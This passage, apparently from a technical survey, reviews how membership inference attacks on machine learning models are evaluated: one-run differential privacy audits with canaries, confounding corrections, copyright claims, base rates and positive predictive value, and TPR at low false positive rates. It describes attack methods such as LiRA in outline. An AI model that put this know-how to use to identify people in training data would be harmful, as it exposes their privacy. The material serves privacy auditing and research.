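| AUC | Area under the curve of the classical rates | Area under the curve of the causal rates |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | Threshold set on the non-members' scores | Threshold set on the scores the target population would get if left out |

(The advantage here is a difference in mean scores. If the score is simply 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member", it equals TPR minus FPR, as before.)

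In the multi-run design, the classical and causal versions differ only by sampling error. They differ by more when the non-members' scores are no longer a good estimate of how the members would have scored if the evaluator had left them out of training.

### One run: interference

The one-run design needs a single model:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 test records and toss a separate coin for each.
2. Train one model on the base set plus the records whose coins showed heads.
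3. Score all 1,000 records with that model.

The two sets are still comparable, but adding one record to the training data changes the model and therefore the scores of all the other records. For example, if two test records are near-copies, training on one lowers the loss on the other. Statisticians call this interference, and it also occurs in vaccine trials, where vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours.

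Averaged over all possible coin tosses and training runs, the classical measures still equal the causal ones. The trouble is that the evaluator has only one run, and its 1,000 scores are not independent, so their errors may not cancel out. Even and colleagues prove that the errors do shrink if training is stable in two ways. Replacing one training record must change the expected loss on a new record by at most a small amount α, and the loss on any other training record by at most a small amount β. With n test records, the error in the estimated advantage is then of the order of

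1/√n + α√n + β√n

Without interference, only the first term would remain. For regularised convex problems, such as ridge regression, α is roughly one divided by the total number of training records. With 1,000 test records in a training set of 50,000, the first term is about 0.03 and the second about 0.0006, so interference hardly matters. β is close to zero for models that fit their training data almost perfectly, because their loss on every training record stays near zero whichever record the evaluator swaps. There is no general guarantee that α is small for deep networks, although one exists for some forms of training with early stopping. The proof covers only the loss attack, and other attacks need a similar assumption about their own scores.

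### Auditing differential privacy in one run

The same design can test a DP claim. Earlier audits estimated the TPR and FPR from hundreds of separately trained models. Some researchers instead attacked many records in one model, but the guesses were not independent, so the usual confidence intervals were not justified. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a bound that holds even when the guesses are dependent. Their auditor prepares a set of canaries, which are records used to measure leakage, and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After a single training run, the auditor ranks the canaries by attack score, guesses "in" for the highest and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

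Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are 1 to 1. Under DP with δ = 0, the model can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that, apart from a correction for δ, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in as many independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with this maximum probability.

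If each guess had less than about an 83.6% chance of being right, an auditor would get 90 or more of 100 guesses right less than 5% of the time. An auditor who gets 90 right can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.6. With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound rises to about 2.0. The bound holds without a stability assumption because interference can only make it looser.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. Their auditor could see every intermediate model and insert artificial gradients (the updates each record contributes during training) that were zero except in one coordinate. For models with proven limits of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best bound, which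 they acknowledge weakens the stated 95% confidence.

A better attack would not close the whole gap. In an idealised example, Steinke and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 100,000 separate bits, which gives an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. The best bound the audit could produce was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, traced such gaps to three causes. They illustrate each with an algorithm that has no privacy at all, so a tight audit would find an unlimited ε:

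- One algorithm publishes a single record, chosen at random. The auditor learns one answer and can only guess the others, so accuracy over many guesses is close to 50%.
- Another publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is only 50.5%, because a single run will probably miss the leak.
- The last publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. An attacker who knows all the other bits can work out the missing one, and DP is supposed to protect against exactly this attacker. The one-run auditor doesn't know the other bits and learns nothing about any of them.

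They prove that the audit is tight only if the number of canaries whose privacy loss is close to the worst possible grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, reached a related condition by treating each coin toss as a bit sent through a noisy channel. One run is enough only if there are many canaries and the algorithm draws at least as many independent noise values. An algorithm that adds noise to 10,000 separate sums can give each of 10,000 canaries its own sum. If it has only ten sums, the canaries must share them, and the auditor needs more runs.

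Xiang and colleagues also replaced the single pair of ε and δ with a curve of the error rates the algorithm allows, a formulation known as f-DP. This made the audit almost exact for plain Gaussian noise. On DP-SGD, the standard DP training method, with CIFAR-10 and 10,000 canaries, the audit gave better bounds than the original method, but they were still not tight. It also detected a mistake in a published variant of DP-SGD, which divided each gradient by the batch size before limiting its length instead of afterwards and so added far too little noise. The original method detected this mistake only when the claimed ε was small.

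The two papers differ on how to place canaries. Xiang and colleagues advise auditors always to avoid interference between canaries. But in an experiment on DP-SGD with ε = 2 and 1,000 coordinates, Keinan and colleagues got an average bound of 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. Eight probably did better because their auditor could abstain. It made only 100 guesses, so extra canaries gave it more clear cases to choose from, whereas Xiang and colleagues' analysis requires a guess for every canary.

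Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess. If eight canaries share a coordinate and the auditor already knows the answers for seven, the noisy sum helps the auditor guess the eighth. In a simplified one-step test, the bounds from this adaptive method kept rising as the number of canaries grew, while the ordinary bounds fell once there were more than five per coordinate.

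Even the better bound of 0.62 is far below the true value of 2. A low one-run bound is therefore weak evidence of privacy, although a high one is strong evidence of a leak. Researchers are still trying to tighten these audits, for example in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026).

### No new runs: confounding

WikiMIA and similar benchmarks use the zero-run design, in which the evaluator gathers known members and known non-members after training and scores both sets with the finished model.

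Interference is still present, and membership is no longer assigned at random. A feature such as a document's topic may affect both its chance of being a member and its score. This is called confounding, and it is why doctors cannot judge a drug just by comparing people who chose to take it with people who did not.

Even and colleagues correct for confounding by giving more weight to non-members that resemble members. They train a classifier to estimate the propensity score π, which is the probability, based on a record's features alone, that the record belongs to the member set. This classifier is a blind baseline used for a different purpose, and the evaluator must also train it on different records from the ones it is applied to. Each non-member then gets weight π/(1 − π). The members need no weights because they already represent the target population, so the correction changes the FPR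 but not the TPR at any given threshold.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows how the weights work. Among members, 90% of images were clean and 10% had added noise, and among non-members the shares were reversed. With 1,000 of each, a clean image has a 90% chance of being a member, so a clean non-member gets a weight of 9 and a noisy one 1/9. The 100 clean non-members then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which matches the members.

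Suppose (with invented rates) that an attack flags 37% of the members, 30% of the clean non-members and 5% of the noisy ones. The correction raises the FPR from 7.5% to 27.5%, so the advantage falls from 29.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The corrected FPR is also a less precise estimate. Because 100 images carry 90% of the weight, the 1,000 non-members give only about as much precision as 120 equally weighted ones.

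Another method is to train a regression on the non-members that predicts a record's score from its features. The regression then estimates what the members would have scored if the model had not trained on them. A third method combines the regression with the weights, and it works if either the regression or the propensity model is correct.

All these corrections depend on the same three assumptions. The groups must overlap, meaning that any kind of record found among the members could also have appeared among the non-members. The features must include everything that affects both membership and the score. In theory the features can draw on the whole record, but a classifier that only counts words cannot correct for a difference in word order. Training must also be stable, for the same reason as in the one-run design.

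### How well the correction works

Even and colleagues first used linear regression on artificial data, where they could run all three designs and knew the true propensity scores. They trained one model with ridge regression and another with DP-SGD, and drew the zero-run non-members from a shifted distribution. The multi-run figures come from 400 trained models per method.

| Evaluation | AUC, ridge regression | AUC, DP-SGD |
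|---|---|---|
| Many runs | 0.561 | 0.504 |
| One run | 0.561 | 0.503 |
| No new runs, uncorrected | 0.669 | 0.616 |
| No new runs, true propensity scores | 0.562 | 0.503 |
| No new runs, estimated propensity scores | 0.595 | 0.512 |

The one-run design lost almost no accuracy here. The zero-run correction worked very well with the true propensity scores, but a real evaluator has to estimate them, and with estimated scores the correction removed only about two thirds of the bias for ridge regression. The correction was also less reliable for the TPR at an FPR of 20%. For DP-SGD, the multi-run estimate was 20.7%, while the zero-run estimate with true propensity scores was 16.5%, give or take about eight points, which is below the 20% expected from guessing.

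The uncorrected DP-SGD curve rose above the limit set by the model's DP guarantee, so an auditor who trusted the curve would have reported a bug in a correct implementation.

On CIFAR-10, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.72 before correction and 0.63 after. Its AUC was 0.65 when the non-members came from the same mixture as the members. (The paper's appendix gives 0.75 before correction and 0.66 after.) This was a fairly easy case because there were only two kinds of image and each set contained both.

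Even and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter language model Pythia on six text sources whose non-members had gone through the overlap filter described earlier. The correction removed most of the apparent leakage on arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, where the filter had caused large shifts, and changed little on the other three. This fits the near-chance results on random splits, although the experiment included no unbiased reference for comparison.

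In a smaller experiment, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model was fine-tuned on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, leaving the other half as non-members for comparison. When titles from Donald Trump's second term were used as non-members instead, the AUC was above 0.95. The correction reduced it to about 0.6, close to the result with the held-out Biden titles.

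### When there is no overlap

If all members date from before a cut-off, all non-members date from after it, and the date is one of the features, then every member has a propensity score π of 1. The weight π/(1 − π) then requires dividing by zero, because no non-member is comparable to a member. The same problem appears gradually in the error bound of Even and colleagues, which has a term proportional to 1/η, where η is the smallest probability of being a non-member for any record of the members' kind.

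Software may still produce a number. The Pythia experiments, for example, limited propensity scores to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. This prevents numerical errors but cannot supply the missing comparison. Regression has the same weakness because it would have to predict scores for old documents after learning only from new ones.

The evaluator can restore overlap by leaving the date out of the features. The press statements also came from different years, but the classifier used only words found in at least 13% of the titles, so a Trump-era title could stand in for a Biden-era one. The close match with the reference suggests that these words captured most of the relevant difference. Coarser features generally make overlap easier to achieve but leave more confounding uncorrected. Without a reference set, the evaluator can't tell how much confounding remains.

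### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a document?

A copyright claim poses the zero-run problem for a single document whose membership is in dispute. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership attack, present or future, can settle such a claim for an ordinary document in a large commercial model. Their argument goes as follows:

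1. The claimant has to reject a null hypothesis, namely that the developer trained the model without the document.
2. To be convincing, the test must have a low FPR. Here the FPR is the probability that a model trained without this document would still make the attack say "member" for it.
3. Estimating that probability directly means training models without the document and running the attack on them. An outsider knows neither the rest of the training data nor the exact training method, and could not afford the computing.
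4. The available substitutes measure something else, or hold only under conditions that ordinary documents rarely meet.
5. The claimant therefore cannot show that the FPR is low.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. The usual substitute for testing it directly is to run the attack on other documents that are certainly non-members and count how often it is wrong. This measures the error rate across documents for one model, but the claim requires the error rate across models for one document. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two rates differ. Suppose that models trained without the disputed document have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that says "member" when the loss is below 0.5 has a true FPR of 50% for the disputed document, but its measured FPR on the other documents is zero.

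Using later documents as non-members adds the time gap to this problem. Comparing documents from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the gap but covers only the newest members. The documents a model is most likely to have memorised are usually older ones, which have had time to spread across the web. The official cut-off may also be wrong, and the developer may have collected a given source much earlier.

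Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. The final version usually differs from its drafts in quality, and publication itself leads other people to write about the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would still assign a much higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because so many other people have written about Harry Potter.

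### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept a test in which the claimant creates the randomness before publication. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and hide it in the code of an article's web page. Later, it would rank all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the chosen string, every string was equally likely to have been chosen, so the chance that the chosen string has one of the ten lowest losses is at most 1%. In general, if the test counts a rank of k or better among M candidates as evidence of training, its FPR is at most k/M. This holds even for an unusual model, because the probability comes from the newspaper's random choice.

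The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The newspaper can insert it without the developer's help, but needs the model's loss on each candidate. The method does not work for articles that are already online without a canary.

Watermarks work similarly. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues report that this works even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

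The remaining option is to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. If there are far more plausible continuations than prompts tried, an accidental match is very unlikely. This argument is looser than the one for canaries, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and the argument assumes they are about equally likely. It is still persuasive for a distinctive passage of several sentences, and the method requires no preparation.

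None of this affects laboratory evaluations or DP audits, in which the evaluator controls the training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept using membership attacks to pick out promising passages from a model's output, as long as someone checks them afterwards.

Even and colleagues reply that canaries and watermarks require action in advance and trust in the model's provider, and that extracting text is much harder than inferring membership. They conclude that valid evaluation of finished models is still worth pursuing. This is a good argument for estimating a model's average leakage, but it doesn't support the copyright claim. Their correction needs a set of known members, and the claimant still has to prove that the disputed document is a member. The correction also averages over many documents scored by one model, so it cannot rule out that this model behaves unusually on the disputed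 document.

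## Equal set sizes and real base rates

Most membership evaluations test as many members as non-members. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) defines attack accuracy as the number of correct guesses on such a balanced set. The base rate, the share of members among the tested records, is then 50%, and a coin toss is right half the time. An outside attacker may face a very different base rate. If a hospital trained its model on 10,000 patients from a city of a million people, a randomly chosen resident has a 1% chance of being a member.

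Equal set sizes do not distort the TPR or the FPR, because each rate is computed on only one of the two sets. Balanced accuracy, the advantage and the AUC don't depend on the ratio of the set sizes either, but ordinary accuracy and the share of "member" verdicts that are correct do.

### From error rates to correct verdicts

That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), which many papers call precision. With a base rate of b, it is

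PPV = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all tested records that are members and get a "member" verdict. The denominator adds the non-members that get one by mistake. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records:

| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Correct "member" verdicts | Wrong "member" verdicts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
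| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The first two rows show the same attack. It makes more mistakes in the second row because there are nearly twice as many non-members, and there are far fewer members to find.

The calculation is easier with odds. A "member" verdict multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 10 for the first attack. Odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. To reach a PPV of 95%, an attack needs a TPR/FPR of 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10% and about 1,900 at 1%. DP with δ = 0 caps this ratio at e^ε, so with ε = 1 a "member" verdict can raise a 1% chance of membership to at most 2.7%.

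Accuracy is a poor measure when members are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the first attack is right about 98.1% of the time, but an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time and learns nothing.

### When members outnumber non-members

Early evaluations often had the opposite imbalance. The CIFAR datasets come with five training images for every test image, and researchers often kept this 5:1 ratio when they tested their attacks. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how much this flattered the results. They attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and changed only the mix of test records:

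| Members to non-members | Precision of the attack | Precision of always answering "member" | FPR of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 64.5% |
| 1:1 | 57.7% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| 1:5 | 21.4% | 16.7% | 64.4% |

The attack found about 88% of the members each time. With the 5:1 mix, it also wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the non-members, so its balanced accuracy was only 61.7%. A paper could still have reported a precision of 87% and a recall (another name for the TPR) of 88%, which sounds like a serious leak. Always answering "member" gives a precision of 83% and a recall of 100%, and its accuracy is 83.3%, compared with 79.1% for the attack.

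Rezaei and Liu therefore asked researchers to report the false positive rate and balanced accuracy. They also concluded that high false positive rates made the attacks fundamentally impractical. That was fair for the attacks they tested, but LiRA, which came a year later, can work at much lower false positive rates.

### When members are rare

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued for low base rates. In their example, a hospital trains a model on patients admitted during an epidemic, and the non-members are the other residents of the city or district. They changed the standard membership experiment so that the probability of drawing a member can be set to any value, and proposed reporting the PPV alongside the advantage.

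Their theoretical example shows how much the two measures can differ. With ε = 5, an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for each member, DP allows an advantage of up to 98 percentage points. Even then, only about half of the "member" verdicts would be correct.

They also tested four attacks on neural networks trained on 10,000 records each. One was the loss attack, and another was Shokri and colleagues' original attack, which trains a classifier on the outputs of shadow models. The other two were new. Merlin adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave a member near a low point of the loss, so for a member the loss should rise more often. Morgan combines Merlin with the loss attack, but also rejects records with an extremely low loss, since these are often just easy to predict. The table gives the best PPV each attack reached,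 averaged over five runs:

| Attack | Purchases, 1 non-member per member | Purchases, 10 per member | News articles, 1 per member | News articles, 10 per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 73.0% | 21.2% | 57.9% | 12.2% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 73.4% | 33.1% | 91.7% | 67.3% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 69.7% | 98.8% | 74.3% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 93.0% |

On the purchase data, the advantage of the loss attack and of Merlin hardly changed with the ratio. About 960 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero, so any loss-attack threshold that caught members also caught these records, and the attack's FPR could not go below about 10%. With ten non-members per member, even a TPR of 100% would give a PPV of only about 50%.

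Morgan kept its high PPV by flagging very few records. In the equal-sized purchase test its advantage was about 0.1 percentage points, so it found roughly ten of the 10,000 members. The leak is real for those people, although it barely changes the average measures. The models were also badly overfitted. The purchase model classified all its training records correctly but only 71% of new ones. When Jayaraman and colleagues trained the models with DP, no attack got a PPV above about 17% with ten non-members per member, even with very weak privacy settings. Always answering "member" would have given a PPV of 9%.

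### LiRA with a threshold from shadow models

The PPV also depends on where the attacker sets the threshold. In most LiRA evaluations, the evaluator uses the true membership labels to find the threshold that gives an FPR of, say, 0.1% on the target model, and reports the TPR at that threshold. A real attacker doesn't have those labels. Jayaraman and colleagues' attacker instead trains a similar model on similar data, finds a good threshold for that model, and applies that threshold to the target.

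In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over to the target when the attack is LiRA. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, and about 197,000 shopping records. They trained models in up to three ways:

- The original way, which copies the LiRA paper. Training images are randomly flipped, shifted and partly covered.
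- With more regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting. For images, these included rotating them, changing their colours, pasting parts of one image into another, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training.
- With regularisation and transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large general image collection.

The experiments did not include regularisation alone on the traffic signs or transfer learning on the shopping records. The extra measures did not reduce the CIFAR-10 models' test accuracy, which was 93.6% with the original training, 94.1% with regularisation and 97.0% with both regularisation and transfer learning.

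For each dataset and training method, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data, so that every record was a member for 128 of them. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 255 as shadow models. This shows how much the results vary between targets, which an evaluation with a single target cannot do.

They set the threshold in two ways. For the optimistic estimate, they used the target's own labelled scores. For the realistic one, they found the threshold that would give the desired FPR on each of the other 255 models, and used the median on the target. They then measured the TPR and FPR on the target and put both into the PPV formula with base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. This avoids building a test set with 99 non-members per member for the 1% base rate.

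With thresholds from the target's own labels and a desired FPR of 0.001%, the PPV was 100% at every base rate. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, and an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives among them. The threshold must therefore be above every non-member's score, which makes the measured FPR zero by construction.

With thresholds from the shadow models, the results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

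| Training | TPR | FPR | PPV at 50% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The attack remained precise against the original models, which were far more confident on their training images than on new ones. Against the regularised models, the PPV fell to 90.9% at a base rate of 10% and to 66.5% at 1%. The standard deviations between targets were 12 and 35 percentage points respectively.

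Such large spreads are not surprising, because a single false positive can change the PPV so much. One false positive among 25,000 non-members is an FPR of 0.004%. With a TPR of 0.22% and a base rate of 1%, it lowers the PPV from 100% to about 36%.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues computed a PPV for each of the 256 targets and averaged the results, which gave 90.9% for the regularised models at a 10% base rate. Putting the models' average TPR and FPR into the formula instead gives 43%. The FPR had a standard deviation of 0.466%, many times its mean of 0.033%. Those two numbers are about what one would get if the threshold had failed on a single model, with an FPR of around 7%, and had worked more or less as intended on the rest. So an attacker would usually do fairly well, but would sometimes collect many false positives without knowing it.

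A small change to LiRA, using one shared estimate of spread for all records instead of a separate one for each, made it more effective on the regularised models. The FPR stayed at 0.002% and the TPR rose to 0.64%. The PPV was 96.7% at a 10% base rate and 80.1% at 1%. Treating the 66.5% as the limit of what LiRA can do therefore overstates privacy.

At a desired FPR of 0.1%, the source of the threshold matters much less, and PPV falls mainly because of low base rates. For the original CIFAR-10 models, thresholds from the target's own labels gave a PPV of 99.0% at a base rate of 50%, 92.0% at 10% and 51.3% at 1%. Thresholds from shadow models gave almost identical results. For the regularised models, shadow thresholds gave 95.4%, 72.8% and 21.6% at the same base rates. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured a TPR of 2.7% for these models with the target's own labels. That would give a PPV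 of about 75% and 22% at the two lower base rates, so better thresholds would hardly have helped.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, applied the same formula to published results. They found only 16 of 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset that would keep a PPV of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, including LiRA on four of its five datasets. For one attack on CIFAR-100 with a TPR of 7.3% and an FPR of 0.1%, the PPV dropped from 98.65% at equal set sizes to 89.02%. For several other combinations, the original papers did not report enough to calculate the PPV. The count of 16 is generous in places because any attack without observed false positives passed, including one that had identified a single member.

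### Which base rate is realistic?

A base rate of 10% or 1% is an assumption about the attacker, who chooses which records to test. The base rate can therefore differ between attacks on the same model. In the hospital example, someone who tests the whole city faces a base rate of 1%. Someone who first obtains a list of 20,000 people who visited the hospital that month, including all 10,000 patients in the training set, faces 50%.

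Rezaei and Liu thought that members would usually be rare but saw no practical way to estimate the true ratio of members to non-members. Even for an image classifier, it's unclear whether the non-members should include all other photographs in the world or only those an attacker might plausibly ask about.

Some attackers do start from even odds. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes one who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, each of patients with a different condition, but not which one, and who can query models from both. An attacker who targets one person often already knows something about them. The relevant base rate is then the probability of membership that the attacker assigned before querying the model. If a colleague's absences from work suggest a 30% chance, a verdict of membership from an attack with a TPR/FPR ratio of 10 raises it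 to 81%.

On the other side, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that an attack threatens privacy only if its "member" verdicts are nearly certain. If one in ten is wrong, anyone the attack names as a member can plausibly deny having been in the data. This argument is persuasive for an accusation that must be proved in court, but less so for an insurer or a blackmailer, who may act on a 50% chance or use the list of names to decide whom to investigate further. Jebreel and colleagues accept that moderate precision can provide such leads. In the table of 10,000 records above, even the attack with a PPV of 9% narrowed the search from 10,000 people to 109, who included ten of the 100 members.

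An auditor can avoid most of this argument by testing equal sets and reporting the TPR and FPR. Readers can then calculate the PPV for whatever base rate they think realistic. A PPV below 100% can also be converted from one known base rate to another, but readers can't tell from it alone what share of the members the attack finds. Another reason to report the two rates is that a DP guarantee limits them. Imitating a low base rate in the test set would be wasteful, because it would leave few members for estimating the TPR. With 10,000 test records and a base rate of 1%, there would be only 100. Extra non-members are worth using if they are available, because they make a low FPR easier to measure and don't bias either rate.

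Thresholds from the target's own labels are also defensible in an audit, because the auditor has the labels and wants to know how much an attacker could learn with a well-chosen threshold. To avoid the artificial 100%, the auditor can choose the threshold on one half of the test records and measure the rates on the other half. However, a paper that makes a claim about outside attackers should set its threshold without the target's labels and report the PPV for a range of plausible base rates.

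### Controlling the share of false verdicts

An attacker with a long list of candidates can partly get around the unknown base rate by letting the scores determine how strict to be. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, do this with a standard statistical procedure. The false discovery rate is the expected share of "member" verdicts that are wrong, counted as zero when there are no such verdicts. Their method can be added to most existing attacks:

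1. Set aside some records that are certainly non-members, called the calibration set.
2. Score the calibration records and the records to be tested.
3. Give each tested record a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration records that look at least as much like members as it does. A non-member has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less.
4. For each possible cut-off, multiply the cut-off by the number of tested records. This is the number of false positives to expect if all of them were non-members. Divide it by the number of records that actually fall below the cut-off.
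5. Choose the most lenient cut-off at which this ratio stays within the desired limit, and call everything below it a member.

The first two rows of the earlier table show why this adapts to the base rate. In both, the attacker tests 10,000 records and would expect 100 false positives at a cut-off of 0.01 if none were members. With a base rate of 50%, 550 records fall below the cut-off, so the estimated share of false verdicts is 100/550, or 18%. With a base rate of 1%, only 109 records do, and the estimate is 92%. An attacker with a limit of 20% would accept the cut-off in the first case and reject it in the second, without knowing the base rate. The estimate is cautious, since the true share in the first case is 9%.

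The guarantee requires the calibration records to be exchangeable with the non-members being tested, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. A time gap between the two sets breaks this condition. A difference between models can also break it, which is the same problem Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found with thresholds. Zhao and colleagues score their calibration records on surrogate models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target.

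One experiment combined the method with LiRA on CIFAR-10 and set a limit of 15% on the false discovery rate. The measured rate was 14.5%, which is within the limit. However, the theorem gives a tighter bound of 7.5%, which is the limit multiplied by the share of non-members (one half here). The measured rate is nearly twice that bound, which suggests that the calibration scores did not quite match those of the target's non-members.

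The reported tests of false discovery control used base rates of 50% and 75%, so they provide little evidence about attacks where members are rare. Low base rates also require a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration records, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. An attacker testing 10,000 records would then expect ten false positives even at the strictest cut-off. To keep the false discovery rate within 10%, the attacker would have to flag at least 100 records, which is the total number of members at a base rate of 1%.

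The method is also of little help to an attacker with a single target. With one tested record, it becomes an ordinary test whose FPR is at most the chosen limit. Suppose the limit and the FPR are both 10%, the TPR is 30%, and the target has a 1% chance of being a member. The attack wrongly labels the target a member in 9.9% of cases, which is within the limit, but only 3% of its "member" labels are correct.

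## Attack success rates and per-sample losses

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A determines with certainty whether each of a particular 0.1% of people is a member, and guesses at random for everybody else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both attacks have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, because Attack A is right about the 0.1% and about half of the remaining 99.9%. But among a million people, Attack A gives 1,000 certain answers, while Attack B's guess about any one person is barely better than random.

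Balanced accuracy can also be misleading because it gives the same weight to both kinds of error, although a wrong "member" verdict usually matters more to an attacker than a missed member. Against a CIFAR-10 model with a test accuracy of 92%, the loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, but its most confident "member" verdicts were no better than guesses. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, and found that only 48% were members. The attack is good at recognising non-members, and all of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members.

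Recognising non-members is usually harmless, but in the earlier example of a person known to be in one of two medical studies, ruling out one study reveals that the person is in the other.

### True positives at a low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the FPR at a low value, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. This measures how many members an attack can identify while making very few false accusations. For the two imaginary attacks, it gives:

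| FPR | TPR of Attack A | TPR of Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |

(Attack A gives the members it is sure of the highest scores and ranks everyone else at random. Attack B reaches a low FPR by randomly dropping most of its "member" verdicts.)

Attack A finds only twice as many members as guessing would at an FPR of 0.1%, but about a hundred times as many at 0.001%. The TPR at one fixed FPR can therefore still understate a leak that affects very few people. This is a good reason to follow Carlini and colleagues' other advice and publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes.

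The choice of measure also changes which real attacks look best. These are some of their results, with 256 shadow models for the attacks that need them:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
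| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long and colleagues' attack confidently classifies only the 10% of records that differ most from all others, so it can't have a high average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, it finds more members at a low FPR than any other attack in the table except LiRA. Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack uses a separate loss threshold for each record, which gives it a lower balanced accuracy than the plain loss attack but a much higher TPR at a low FPR.

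The AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, since more than half of the area under a typical curve comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would want to operate. Attack A's AUC is 0.5005, not the figure of about 0.51 that Carlini and colleagues give. They also tried several versions of LiRA that differed only in how they transformed the model's confidence. The AUCs were all between 0.68 and 0.72, but the TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

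Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found a case where the AUC ranks two attacks in the wrong order for identifying members. On their original CIFAR-10 models, the plain loss attack had an AUC of 60.0% and offline LiRA only 55.6%. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the loss attack had a TPR of 0.10%, the same as guessing, while offline LiRA had 3.26%. On the models with more regularisation, offline LiRA's AUC was 49.3%, slightly below chance, but its TPR was still 0.54%, about five times the chance level.

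### What the averages still tell

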